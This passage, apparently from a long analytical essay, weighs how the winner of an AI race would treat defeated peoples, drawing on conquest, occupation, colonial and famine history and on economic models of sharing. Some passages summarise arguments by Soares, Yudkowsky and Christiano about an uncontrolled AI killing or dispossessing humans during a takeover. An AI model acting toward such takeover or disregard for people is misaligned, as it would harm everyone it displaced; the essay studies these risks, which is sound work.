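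About half of the states that have lost their independence by force since 1816 later regained it. Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of revival, and that few occupiers achieve their long-term political aims. Resistance gives the losers a better chance of recovering their independence, but *Draining the Sea* suggests that it also gives the occupier a reason to kill them. If a winner's advantage were permanent, resistance would still put the losers in danger but offer little hope of independence.

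Lying between two rivals exposed states to conquest more than weakness did. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) uses event history analysis to estimate what made states more likely to die at any given time. It finds only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Buffer states, those between two rivals, were much more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would seize them first. That danger would be greatest during an AI race, since once one side had won, it would no longer need to take a country just to keep a rival out.

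### Which wars the evidence leaves out

The best-known cases are a biased sample. Melos is famous because Thucydides wrote about it and because the massacre shocked other Greeks, which suggests they didn't expect it. Far fewer people have heard of Potidaea, and historians had little to write about a city that paid its tribute and carried on as before. Estimates of the chance of massacre based on famous examples will therefore probably be too high.

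Studies that include every war of a given type avoid this problem, but they may make conquest look too mild. *Civilized Barbarism* points out that most research on wartime harm to civilians covers civil wars or wars between states and leaves out colonial wars, though those were bloody. It names *Draining the Sea* as the only exception, and even that study starts in 1945 and doesn't ask whether colonial wars have causes of their own. The Black War wouldn't appear in a list of interstate wars, because the British didn't recognise a Tasmanian state. Yet the wars that researchers leave out may be the most relevant, because an AI-enabled winner could be further ahead of its rivals than any European power was of another.

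The studies also mostly count civilians who die during a war, but L depends on the decades that follow. A government may bomb cities to force a surrender and then help to rebuild them, as the United States did in Japan. It may also wait until its enemy has disarmed before destroying it, as Rome did with Carthage. Wartime killing is an imperfect guide to how a victor will treat people who have stopped fighting.

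### Whether the post-1945 norm would bind a dominant winner

Most of the worst cases happened before 1945. Since then, governments have mostly accepted a norm, written into the UN Charter, against taking each other's territory by force. Fazal's 2004 study finds that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945. If the norm explains the change and would also restrain a country that nobody could resist, then Melos and Carthage are weak evidence about the future.

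Some researchers doubt that so much changed. In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of *How States Die*, Lemke can't reproduce Fazal's finding when he leaves out the developed world. In the developing world, death became less likely after 1945 only for entities that control territory without being sovereign states, even though the norm is supposed to protect sovereign states. Dan Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), he finds that large conquests have become rarer but states still seize small areas and then try to avoid a war over them.

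Rules against killing civilians have been less effective than the norm against conquest. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2011) studies all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and finds no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians. Every war studied in *Draining the Sea* took place after the Second World War, when governments had already condemned genocide.

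The norm against conquest could plausibly still hold under a dominant winner. The United States came out of the Second World War far stronger than its allies, and it used that position to help ban conquest rather than take more land for itself. Conquest may also have declined more because states wanted less territory than because of the norm. *Holding the World Together?* (Schultz 2025) explains that industry, services and trade have made countries rich without new land, so the decline might last even if the norm weakened, unless the sources of growth and military power changed dramatically. Advanced AI could bring such a change. Most governments also have little territory left to claim. Schultz estimates that 80% of neighbouring pairs of states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago.

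China partly fits this pattern. It has settled many border disputes, but it keeps dangerous claims on Taiwan, on land India holds and in the South China Sea. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, imagines China following the American path of first taking the territory it wants and then enforcing limits on everyone else. Most countries could tolerate that, but Taiwan would already have lost its independence.

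The opposing case is that the norm against conquest has worked only because powerful states had something to fear. Fazal argues in *State Death* that the norm depends on American power and preferences, and that conquest could become common again if either changed. In her 2022 essay, she writes that some states obey the norm because they have no territorial ambitions, or have absorbed it so deeply that they wouldn't consider breaking it. Others want to avoid the wars that land disputes cause, or fear punishment. A dominant winner would have nobody to punish it and little reason to worry about a major war. Fazal also credits nuclear weapons and superpower rivalry with making the postwar powers careful, and a decisive strategic advantage would remove both.

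Countries have already enforced the norm against conquest less forcefully against stronger offenders. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, but no coalition sent armies to drive a nuclear-armed Russia out of Ukraine. The United States may itself break the norm. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, warn that President Trump's threats to take territory by force challenge a prohibition dating from 1928. Moses, in *The New Politics of Territorial Expansion*, observes that preventing genocide can require military action, which has long been in tension with the norm against conquest. Outsiders couldn't take such action to rescue a persecuted population from a country able to defeat all the others together.

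The example of 1945 is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the United States faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union within a few years. That case can't show how a country would behave if it expected never to face an equal again. Restraint would be more likely to last after victory if it came from inside the winning country, such as from its citizens' values or a lack of interest in foreign land, than if it came from fear of retaliation.

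Even a winner that respected the norm against taking territory could control everyone else. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government and claimed no Hungarian territory. A dominant country could do the same worldwide without changing any borders. The losers would have no effective say over the country that controlled them, but a winner that didn't want their land would have one less reason to kill them or drive them out.

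## Poverty and recovery after defeat or under foreign rule

A winner that spares the losers could still leave them poor. In March 1946 the British authorities cut the basic ration in their zone of occupied Germany to about 1,000 calories a day, less than half of what most adults need. By 1956, West Germans had higher incomes than Germans did before the war. L, the value of losing, therefore depends on how long poverty lasts as well as how severe it is.

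### The phoenix factor

Organski and Kugler (1977), in *The Costs of Major Wars*, followed winners, losers and neutral countries through 32 cases, most of them from the two world wars. They compared each country's actual growth with a projection of its pre-war trend. The war made little lasting difference to winners and neutrals. Losers fell well behind at first but caught up with their pre-war trend within 15 to 20 years, and some overtook the winners. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the phoenix factor.

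Standard growth theory gives a reason to expect recovery after a war. War usually destroys buildings and machines faster than it destroys skills, and a new machine adds more output where few are left. In a simple textbook model where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, bombing that destroys half the capital but spares the workforce cuts output by about 21%. It also raises the return on new capital by about 59%, which gives investors a strong reason to rebuild.

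The phoenix factor has weaknesses as evidence about how people live after defeat. Organski and Kugler studied how war shifts power between states, and a state can regain its power while its people still live badly. Pre-war growth is also a questionable baseline. The years before 1939 included the Great Depression, which makes the old growth path easy to regain, and nearly every industrial economy boomed after 1945, including those of neutral countries.

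Chupilkin and Kóczán (2022), in *The economic consequences of war*, compare each country at war with a weighted mix of similar countries that were at peace in the same years. Five years after the war ended, 27% of the 62 losers still had income per head significantly below this benchmark, against 7% of the 109 winners. The losers include governments that rebels overthrew, and civil wars do more lasting damage than wars between states. Five years after a war between states on a country's own soil, income per head was only about 2 percentage points below the benchmark.

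Another recent estimate of recovery time is longer. Using records from 60 countries since 1870, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of War*, find that in a war of average intensity, output in the country where the fighting happens drops by nearly 10% within about four years and takes about 12 years to recover fully. Losers of wars between states have a sharper fall than winners. The 12-year recovery is still quicker than Organski and Kugler's 15 to 20 years, probably because the world wars were much more destructive than an average war.

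Income per head does not account for people who died. Chupilkin and Kóczán find that five years after a war on their territory, countries still had about 4% fewer people and about 9% less capital than their comparisons. Studies like these also need economic records from before and after the war, and few exist for most of the peoples European empires conquered.

Rich countries seem to recover from war much better than poor ones. In *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013), Kugler, Kook Kang and colleagues, a team that included one of the two original researchers, examined the most severe wars after 1920. The most developed countries recovered from immense destruction within a generation. Less developed ones regained only part of their earlier performance, and the least developed fell into lasting poverty traps, in which people are too poor to save and invest their way out.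 Kugler and colleagues warn that the Second World War may be a poor guide to recovery in countries such as Iraq and Afghanistan.

Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), in *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery*, studied 158 conflicts that ended between 1946 and 2024 and found few strong recoveries. Even where peace lasted, economies regained only a modest part of the output they had lost to the war. People went back to work, but firms had trouble raising money and replaced little of their lost machinery, so the investment boom that textbooks predict didn't happen. Where fighting resumed, output didn't recover at all.

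A defeated state may also be too weak to organise a recovery. The Loop's *What Ukraine and Russia might look like after the war* contrasts Argentina and Chile, whose states grew stronger after winning wars in the 19th century, with Paraguay and Peru, which lost. Paraguay lost much of its territory in a war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay that ended in 1870, and historians still dispute what share of its population it lost.

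Americans or Chinese who survived a defeat would probably recover more like Germans than like Paraguayans, because both countries have many engineers and skilled workers and governments that can collect taxes. If a person's income halved and then climbed steadily back over 15 years, the total loss would be nearly four years' worth of pre-war income. That loss would be serious, but it would leave L well above 0 for most people. The same percentage fall in income could kill people who were already close to hunger. Poor countries that never entered the race would therefore be in more danger from a war that disrupted the world economy, even if no one attacked them.

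### Occupiers who took and occupiers who rebuilt

West Germany began to recover only after the victors decided to allow it. In March 1946 the Allies, who were already dismantling German factories, agreed to limit the country's heavy industry to about half its 1938 level. Then relations with the Soviet Union broke down, and American officials concluded that they needed a prosperous Germany on their side. The United States and Britain raised the limits in 1947. The Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, brought western Germany about $1.4 billion, and in 1953 its creditors wrote off roughly half of its foreign debt.

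Being allowed to produce and trade probably mattered more to recovery than the aid did. Kugler and colleagues find that foreign aid made little difference to recovery in the most developed countries, though it can help poorer ones if it is large and sustained.

American planners also meant at first to take reparations from Japan and limit its industry, but they reversed course around 1948, again because of the Cold War. After the Korean War began in 1950, the American army bought trucks and other supplies from Japanese factories. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Japanese income per head fell by about half between 1940 and 1945, regained its 1940 level in the mid-1950s and was about four times that level by 1973.

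The Soviet Union, which had lost some 27 million people in the war, wanted compensation. It shipped home perhaps a third of the industrial capacity in its zone of Germany, and then, until the end of 1953, took part of what the remaining factories made. The economist Paul Marer estimated that about $14 billion in resources flowed from Eastern Europe to the Soviet Union in the first decade after the war. That is about as much as the United States gave Western Europe under the Marshall Plan.

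The extraction didn't last. East German workers rose up in June 1953, and although Soviet tanks crushed the revolt, Moscow cancelled the remaining reparations. By the 1970s it was selling oil to its satellites for less than the world price, and economists were arguing about the size of the subsidy. A foreign ruler can apparently go from taking wealth from its subjects to subsidizing them within a generation, without giving them any more say in how they are governed.

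When Germany reunited in 1990, the east produced about 43% as much per person as the west. Few East Germans were by then going without food, housing or medical care. They were poor mostly in comparison with West Germans, and West German television made the difference more obvious. Reparations probably explain less of the gap in output than forty years of central planning and weak trade with richer countries.

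Wartime Germany took much more from the countries it occupied. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, France at first paid 400 million francs a day in "occupation costs", more than the German authorities could spend, and by 1943 it was paying 500 million. Germany also took 92% of France's oil and put prisoners of war and 649,000 conscripted civilians to work in its factories. French adults were left with about 1,500 calories a day. *How much can a victor force the vanquished to pay?* (2008) uses a growth model of the occupied French economy and finds that, even by its lower-bound estimates, the payments forced French people to cut their consumption severely. The labour draft and falling real wages made this worse.

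Some occupied countries gave up much less than others. Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* reports that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth. The book attributes such differences to politics. Denmark had surrendered within hours and kept its own government until 1943, and some Danish companies made good profits from the occupation.

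Official figures can exaggerate the hunger because farmers hid food, about 20–25% of farm output in the Netherlands. Black markets helped people with money or relatives on farms, but they couldn't make up for an overall shortage. In Greece, German requisitions and a British naval blockade led to a famine in the winter of 1941–42, and hunger may have killed 300,000 people during the occupation. Germany had even less reason to keep people fed in Poland and the occupied Soviet Union, because it planned to remove most of the population there.

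### When conquest pays

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, argues that ruthless occupiers have profited from modern countries, even though one might expect the people there to prevent it by striking, sabotaging the factories and hiding what they made. The book covers the German occupations of both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe.

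Modern economies are easier to exploit than poor ones because they produce a larger surplus, which an occupier can take through the existing tax offices, railways and central bank. City people can't grow their own food, so they depend on wages and ration cards that the occupier controls. Owners and officials have a lot to lose by resisting, and most cooperate. In Scherner and White's account, Germany mobilised the richer occupied countries more thoroughly than the poorer ones.

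The Ruhr shows how hard it is for a whole population to keep resisting an occupier. French and Belgian troops occupied this coal and steel region in January 1923 to collect unpaid reparations. German workers refused to cooperate, and their government printed money to support them, which sped up ruinous inflation. The government called off the resistance in September.

Liberman thinks a conservative estimate would value a subject country, economically, at half as much as a committed ally. Occupiers gained less from conquest when they weren't ruthless enough, when the conquered economy was undeveloped, or when they cared more about strategy than money. Those who wanted to develop the economy also gained less when they had too little time for the investment to pay off.

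These conditions help explain why victors behaved so differently. Germany was fighting for its survival and took what it could use at once, even when this ruined the economies it took from. The Soviet Union needed machinery immediately after 1945, but a few years later it needed stable satellites more. The United States was already the richest country in the world, so it had little to gain from seizing German coal and Japanese steel and much more to gain from allies having them.

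A victor who expects to rule for a long time has a reason to keep the losers productive. The economist Mancur Olson compared such rulers to a bandit who settles down and taxes a village every year instead of burning it once. The village may still fare badly. Suppose each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1% of its untaxed level. The ruler then collects the most by taxing at 50%. At that rate, output halves and the ruler takes half of what is left, so the villagers keep a quarter of what they would have had untaxed. A secure ruler could therefore exploit the losers for generations without starving them or letting them get rich. The United States treated Germany and Japan much better than this because it wasn't trying to maximise what it took.

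### Colonial rule and later incomes

Colonial empires ruled people for much longer than any of these occupations lasted. Comparing rich former colonies with poor ones can mislead, though, because empires may have taken the most promising places sooner. *Colonialism and Modern Income* (Feyrer and Sacerdote, 2009) tries to avoid this problem by studying islands colonized in the age of sail. Ships depended on the wind, so Europeans reached some islands centuries before others for reasons that had little to do with the soil or the people. Wind patterns therefore distributed colonial rule across the islands somewhat randomly, creating what economists call a natural experiment.

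Feyrer and Sacerdote study 81 small islands that European powers colonised between 1492 and 1916 (Jakiela 2026, *Colonialism*). They use wind speed and direction to predict how long each island was a colony, and find that islands with longer predicted periods had higher incomes around 2000. They estimate that an extra century of colonial rule raised income per head by about 40%.

The method assumes that wind affects today's incomes only through colonial rule. Islands on the main sailing routes also had more trade and more visitors, which could have made them richer whoever governed them. Feyrer and Sacerdote find that islands with valuable exports in colonial times are wealthier today, but that time as a colony still has an effect after accounting for those exports. Years under colonial rule after 1700 seem to have helped more than earlier years, which suggests that the kind of rule mattered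 as well as its length. The islands' experience of democracy didn't predict their incomes.

*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, argues that the kind of colonial rule affected how rich former colonies later became. Where Europeans could settle safely, as in New Zealand, they built institutions that protected property, because they meant to live under them. Where malaria and yellow fever killed most settlers, as in much of West Africa, they set up institutions to extract wealth and ship it abroad, and the governments that took over at independence often kept them. Acemoglu and colleagues used the death rates of early settlers to isolate the effect of institutions, much as Feyrer and Sacerdote used wind to isolate the effect of colonial rule. They estimated that differences in institutions explain about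 three-quarters of the differences in income between former colonies.

The economist David Albouy later criticised the data because more than half of the 64 countries were assigned death rates from other countries. But other evidence supports the argument, some of it from within a single colony. In some districts of British India, the government gave landlords the right to collect land revenue, while in others it collected the revenue from villages or individual farmers. Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer found that the landlord districts had lower farm yields and fewer schools long after independence.

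India as a whole gained little from a long colonial period. Maddison estimates that income per head rose by less than a fifth between 1820 and independence in 1947.

### Famine in Bengal

Bengal, one of the landlord provinces, had about 60 million people when famine struck in 1943. Most estimates put the deaths at two to three million. Japan had conquered Burma the year before, which cut off rice imports, and a cyclone and a crop disease had damaged the harvest. British officials had removed rice and tens of thousands of boats from the coast to keep them from Japanese invaders, which left many people unable to fish or get to market. Wartime spending pushed the price of rice far beyond what rural labourers could afford. The War Cabinet in London refused or cut back repeated requests for grain because it wanted the ships for other purposes.

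The economist Amartya Sen calculated that Bengal had only about 5% less food in 1943 than its average over the previous five years, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. In his view, people starved because they couldn't afford the food that existed. Other historians think the harvest was much worse than the official figures Sen used. Either way, a government that answered to Bengali voters would have had far stronger reasons to bring in grain and control prices.

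India has had no famine on this scale since independence, although its people were hardly richer in the 1950s than in the 1930s. Independence alone doesn't prevent famine, as tens of millions of people starved in China between 1959 and 1961 under their own government. Sen credits elections and a free press, which make hunger politically damaging for a government. Political subordination can therefore lead to absolute deprivation even when the ruler doesn't want anyone to starve, if the ruler has other priorities and the hungry can't vote.

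### How foreign rule can both starve people and enrich their descendants

The island study and the Bengal famine are compatible because they concern different people. The study measures the average income of whoever lived on each island in 2000. On many Caribbean islands, disease, forced labour and violence had killed most of the original inhabitants within a few generations of the Europeans' arrival. Planters replaced them with enslaved Africans, many of whom died young in the sugar fields. Most of the islanders who now have the higher incomes descend from these Africans. Most people in New Zealand and Australia descend from settlers, so high average incomes there mainly show how the winners' families did.

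How much this should raise L depends on whose lives we count. Someone who cares mainly about people alive at the defeat, and their children, should give most weight to the first few decades, which were often terrible. A bad century might be acceptable for the sake of many better ones if every later generation counts equally, but those generations would also have existed, in some form, without the defeat.

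The 40% figure also compares longer with shorter colonial rule, because almost every island in the sample eventually became a colony. It can't show how the islands would have fared if they had stayed independent and traded freely. Japan avoided colonisation in the 19th century, hired foreign engineers, bought foreign machines and industrialised under its own government. L compares losing with winning, so a finding that people became richer under some kinds of subjection than under others doesn't show that subjection was good for them.

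### Why some losers became rich

After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union became more generous to their defeated enemies when it served their strategic interests, not simply because time had passed. West Germans and Japanese were lucky that the United States soon needed allies. American plans of 1945 and 1946 would have kept both peoples much poorer, but the United States dropped those plans because it feared the Soviet Union more than it feared its former enemies. The Soviet Union also began to treat East Germany better once unrest there threatened its hold on Central Europe.

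A victor's need for local labour often kept the losers alive but did less for their living standards. The settlers who took Tasmania wanted pasture and had little need for the labour of the people living there. Caribbean planters needed workers badly, but many found it profitable to work people to death while new captives were cheap. Workers did better when they were hard to replace and the victor needed their willing effort. In the Ruhr after 1945, the Allies gave coal miners far larger rations than other Germans because Europe was short of coal and hungry miners dug less.

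Losers who became rich also had access to foreign markets and technology. Japanese firms licensed American inventions and sold their products to American customers. East Germany traded mostly with other planned economies, and Western export controls kept it from getting advanced equipment. A victor can impoverish a country just by denying it that access. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the United Nations kept up an embargo that blocked most of its oil exports until the end of 1996, and Saddam Hussein's government made matters worse by rejecting earlier offers to let Iraq sell oil for food. Iraq kept its own government and most Iraqis never saw a foreign soldier, but they became far poorer than before the war.

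## What AI changes in how a winner would treat the losers

After 1945, West Germans and Japanese recovered partly because the United States wanted allies. Miners in the Ruhr ate better than their neighbours because the Allies wanted coal. A winner with very capable AI might neither want anything from the people it had beaten nor fear them. That would remove many of the reasons past victors had to kill or exploit the defeated, and many of the reasons they had to let them prosper.

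### When nobody needs the losers' work

Victors enslaved people mostly because they needed workers. A winner whose machines did every job better and more cheaply would gain nothing by forcing people to work. But AI may take over office work years before robots can build houses or pick fruit, and until then a winner might still find forced labour useful.

The need for workers has also protected people. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because they bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten those organisations' hold on power, by voting or rebelling. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' work has a reason to build schools and run honest courts, because these make citizens more productive. Once AI replaces that work, the government can tax AI companies instead. Spending on schools then brings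 no return, and citizens who earn nothing have little to bargain with.

Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries with oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil, since oil runs out and needs workers to extract it. Their main exception is Norway, which has saved more than $300,000 of oil money per citizen, but it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found the oil.

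A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much, and that the argument assumes AI will stop improving when it can do every job but isn't yet dangerous. The second objection matters less for L, which already assumes that people keep control of the AI. The first is fair, and the wider evidence on the resource curse is mixed. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) explains that most studies find worse health and schooling in resource-rich states, but many compare those states with others of equal income. Oil inflates income, so this makes oil states look worse than they are. A few studies that avoid the problem find that resources help.

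Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* is mainly about citizens and their own governments. Foreign losers would start with even less influence, since most couldn't vote in the winning country. Drago and Laine think that states would find it hard to extend a basic income to non-citizens, and that the result might resemble "a global caste system based on country of birth".

Perhaps the losers could still trade with the winner. Economists have known since the 19th century that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is better at making everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) gives the example of two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the efficient country needs 26 hours and the inefficient one needs 50. If the efficient country swaps 30 buns for 15 of the other's hot dogs, they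 need 25 and 45 hours.

Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, points out that this reasoning assumes both parties go on existing. It doesn't guarantee that a worker's wage will be enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work often didn't earn enough to pay for their hay. The land someone lives on may also be worth more to a stronger party than anything that person could sell.

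Unlike horses, people can work for each other. If the winner's factories made every foreign worker uncompetitive, the losers could still grow food, teach children and build houses much as they do now, so long as they kept their land, energy supplies and trade among themselves. Automation in the winning country wouldn't by itself make the losers poorer than they are today, but it would mean that the winner lost little by making them poorer in some other way.

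### Ruling without terror

Of the motives for harming the losers, fear of resistance seems the most likely to weaken with AI. Armies have burned villages because they couldn't find the guerrillas who lived off them, and Athens destroyed Melos to frighten other islands. A winner that used AI to track every message, payment and journey could find the few people organising a revolt, so it wouldn't need to punish everyone around them. If nobody thought a revolt could succeed, a massacre would add no deterrence. People who stayed out of politics might be physically safer than under most past conquerors.

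AI soldiers would also follow orders more reliably. Drago and Laine expect control of an AI army to be more centralised, because fewer people would have to go along with an order. They also expect it to be tighter, because software rather than custom would set what each unit may do. A government could therefore stop local killings like the one at Cape Grim, but it could also order a massacre without having to find soldiers willing to carry it out or worry that they would talk.

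A winner would still worry that the losers might resist by building a rival AI. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, discusses a similar fear in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which is about an AI that nobody controls and that doesn't care about people. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it. A commenter replies that assigning several superintelligent police to every human being would take almost none of such an AI's resources.

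A human winner could monitor the losers just as easily, and most people would rather not kill millions if they had an easy alternative. The winner's fear of a rival AI therefore probably threatens the losers' freedom more than their lives. They might live under permanent inspection and use only the AI the winner allowed them. How intrusive these controls would need to be depends on how well the winner could defend itself. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks defences could become good enough to keep people safe from others with far more resources, though *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2024 essay, asserts this without showing how.

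Losing all power to resist would also leave the losers worse off. To explain why some oil-rich rulers are generous, Eibl and Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. They argue that Oman did better because its rulers had faced a mass movement that wanted to overthrow them, and spent money on the population to win it away from the rebels.

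Eibl and Hertog then test this explanation across countries worldwide. In the 15 years after such a threat began, secondary-school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher in oil-rich states that faced one than in those that didn't. They find no similar benefit from separatist movements. Better clinics don't satisfy people who want their own country, and governments often respond to separatists with force or by withdrawing services.

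Both findings are discouraging for the losers of an AI race. If the winner's control were complete, it would be like an oil ruler who faces no rebels, whom Eibl and Hertog expect to enrich a small circle and neglect everyone else. If its control were incomplete, a defeated nation demanding independence would look more like a separatist movement than a revolution in the winner's capital, so the winner might repress it instead of providing clinics. The losers might do better by demanding equal citizenship in the winner's state, but few defeated nations would want that.

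### Land and allies

AI could make a winner want the losers' land either less or more. A country that grows rich from software and automated factories has little use for another country's wheat fields. But factories, data centres and power plants need land, and Drago and Laine expect land and energy to stay valuable after human labour has lost its value. A winner that wanted the losers' land but not their labour would have the same motives as the settlers in Tasmania, a combination that has been among the worst for the defeated.

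A winner could build in deserts, at sea or eventually in space, but this might be slower. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an expanding AI by something like a month rather than a year. Human winners would have a much stronger reason than an AI to accept the delay, because they need a habitable Earth too, but they could still put the dirtiest industry where the losers live.

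The winner would mostly stop needing allies, since nobody could challenge it. It would then have no strategic reason to pay for anyone's recovery, and it would have less need for the chipmaking machines or bases that give some countries influence today.

The winner's lack of rivals would also help the losers. Drago and Laine worry that a state which taxed its AI companies to support people without jobs would fall behind states that didn't. A dominant winner wouldn't face that risk, so it could be more generous. Christiano thinks that in an AI takeover, people would be most likely to die because powerful AI systems were fighting each other. He argues that a lead of even a few days might decide such a war, so each AI would take whatever helped it win. The most dangerous time for the losers of a race between states may likewise be just before one side wins.

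### When the winner's values decide

If a winner neither needs nor fears the losers, its treatment of them depends mostly on what it wants as an end in itself. Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI. Killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by perhaps a billionth or a trillionth, so even a very weak preference for keeping people alive, or for killing them, would matter more than that gain.

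AI-enabled dominance would make the winner's ideology more important. The Nazis diverted trains and soldiers from the war to murder Jews. AI would make such a policy easier to carry out, and no outside power could stop it. AI would also make tolerance safer, because the losers could not threaten a winner that merely disliked their religion or politics.

A winner might also harm the losers while trying to help them. Canadian and Australian officials who took indigenous children from their families often believed they were rescuing the children. In the discussion under his post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares suspects that people who gained power over weaker aliens would be tempted to improve them rather than give them what they asked for. Christiano thinks most people would stop if the aliens plainly hated it. The record of colonial governments suggests that people often don't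 stop, at least when they see those they are trying to help as children.

The range of possible outcomes is therefore wider than it was for past losers. A conqueror who needed workers had to keep enough of the losers alive and working. An AI-enabled winner could kill them all, leave them idle and free, or make them all rich.

### What generosity would cost

The best argument that a winner would make the losers rich is that doing so would cost it almost nothing. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asks what happens to conflicts over resources if AI makes the world a thousand times richer. "Paretotopian" refers to outcomes that nearly everyone would prefer to the present.

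The argument uses logarithmic utility, under which extra wealth matters less the more a party has. If a party's utility is the natural logarithm of its resources, every doubling adds about 0.69, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

Suppose the world's resources total 1, split equally between the future winner and the losers. The total then grows to 1,000, and the winner decides how to divide it. If the winner keeps everything, its utility rises by ln(1,000/0.5), or about 7.60. If it gives the losers 1%, they get 10, which is 20 times what they had before, and the winner's gain falls only to about 7.59.

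| Losers' share of the new total | What they receive | Compared with before | Utility the winner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | The same | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 10 | 20 times as much | 0.01 |
| 10% | 100 | 200 times as much | 0.11 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,000 times as much | 0.69 |

As the last row shows, a winner gains 0.69 in utility by taking everything instead of splitting it equally, both before and after the growth, because either way it doubles its resources. Logarithmic utility therefore gives no reason to think that growth makes a winner less eager for the other half. But growth does greatly reduce the utility a winner gives up to keep the losers at a given standard of living. Leaving them what they originally had lowers the winner's utility by 0.69 without growth and by 0.0005 with it, about 1,400 times less.

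Real winners may care even less about the other half than the formula implies. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges that most people would try much harder to double an ordinary income than to double a fortune. But some winners might care more. A winner that wanted to fill the galaxy with its own descendants could value every unit of resources equally, and would then see the losers' 1% as worth 20 times everything they used to own.

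The winner's loss of utility from being generous also depends on how much growth has already happened. If resources had grown by only 50%, leaving the losers their original 0.5 would take a third of the total and lower the winner's utility by 0.41. After tenfold growth, the loss would be 0.05. A thousandfold increase takes about 200 years at 3.5% a year, which Drexler gives as typical of the recent past, and about 26 years even at 30%. The winner would therefore still give up a lot by being generous in the first years after a victory, when it might also be least sure of its control.

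Another reason Drexler expects sharing is that trying to grab everything starts fights. A fight could destroy far more than the extra share is worth, so the best plan is to aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair. This is a good reason for rivals to make a deal before anyone has won, but it wouldn't restrain a winner with a decisive strategic advantage, which could take everything without much risk.

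### Whether the winner would want to give

Yudkowsky argues that even if sparing people would take very little of an AI's resources, the AI is likely to do it only if it wants to. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 0.00000005% of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. For Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, the same fraction would be $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't send it to a stranger for no reason.

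In this example, the winner would have to care only slightly about the losers to leave them richer than before. Suppose it maximizes its own logarithmic utility plus *w* times the losers'. Its preferred division then gives the losers a share of *w*/(1 + *w*). With a weight of 1%, they get just under 1% and are about 20 times richer than before. With a weight of 0.05%, they are as rich as before. With a weight of 0, they get nothing, however rich the world becomes, which is Yudkowsky's point.

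Soares and Christiano disagree about whether an AI would care about people even slightly. Soares thinks that giving an AI any real concern for people is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values. Christiano replies that humans, the one intelligent species we know, care a little about weaker creatures and already spend more than a trillionth of their resources on the environment, on strangers and even on gods they doubt exist. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a later post that tries to advance the debate, calls it unresolved.

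Soares's doubts mostly don't apply to a human winner, because people do care about others, and citizens of the winning country would have relatives, friends, business partners or fellow believers among the losers. But the trillionth shares Christiano discusses wouldn't help the losers much, because his figures assume an AI with the resources of whole galaxies. If the world became only a thousand times richer, losers who started with half its wealth would need 0.05% of the new total to stay as rich as they were. A millionth would leave them with 0.2% of what they had.

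Foreign aid suggests that governments can give more than 0.05%. In recent years rich countries have given roughly 0.3% of their national income, which in the example would make the losers six times as rich as before. But some of that aid bought influence against rivals, which a dominant winner wouldn't need. Several donors, including the United States, also cut aid deeply in 2025 even though they were still rich.

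Not everyone in the winning country would have to be generous. If the people who owned a tenth of its wealth each gave away a tenth of what they had, the losers would have their 1%. This works only if the rest of the country allows it. A government that wanted the losers weak could forbid such gifts, as governments now block money transfers to countries under sanctions.

People also have desires that would be worse for the losers than indifference. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asks why an AI with a trace of human kindness wouldn't also have a trace of other human desires, such as the desire to "enjoy exercising arbitrary power over others". That is speculation about an AI, but plenty of human rulers have had this desire. Another commenter notes that people who wish chickens well would hardly mind a future without any, and humanity keeps billions of them in miserable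 conditions to make meat slightly cheaper. The losers are in a better position than chickens because they can talk and belong to the same species as the winners, but neither fact has reliably protected people in the past.

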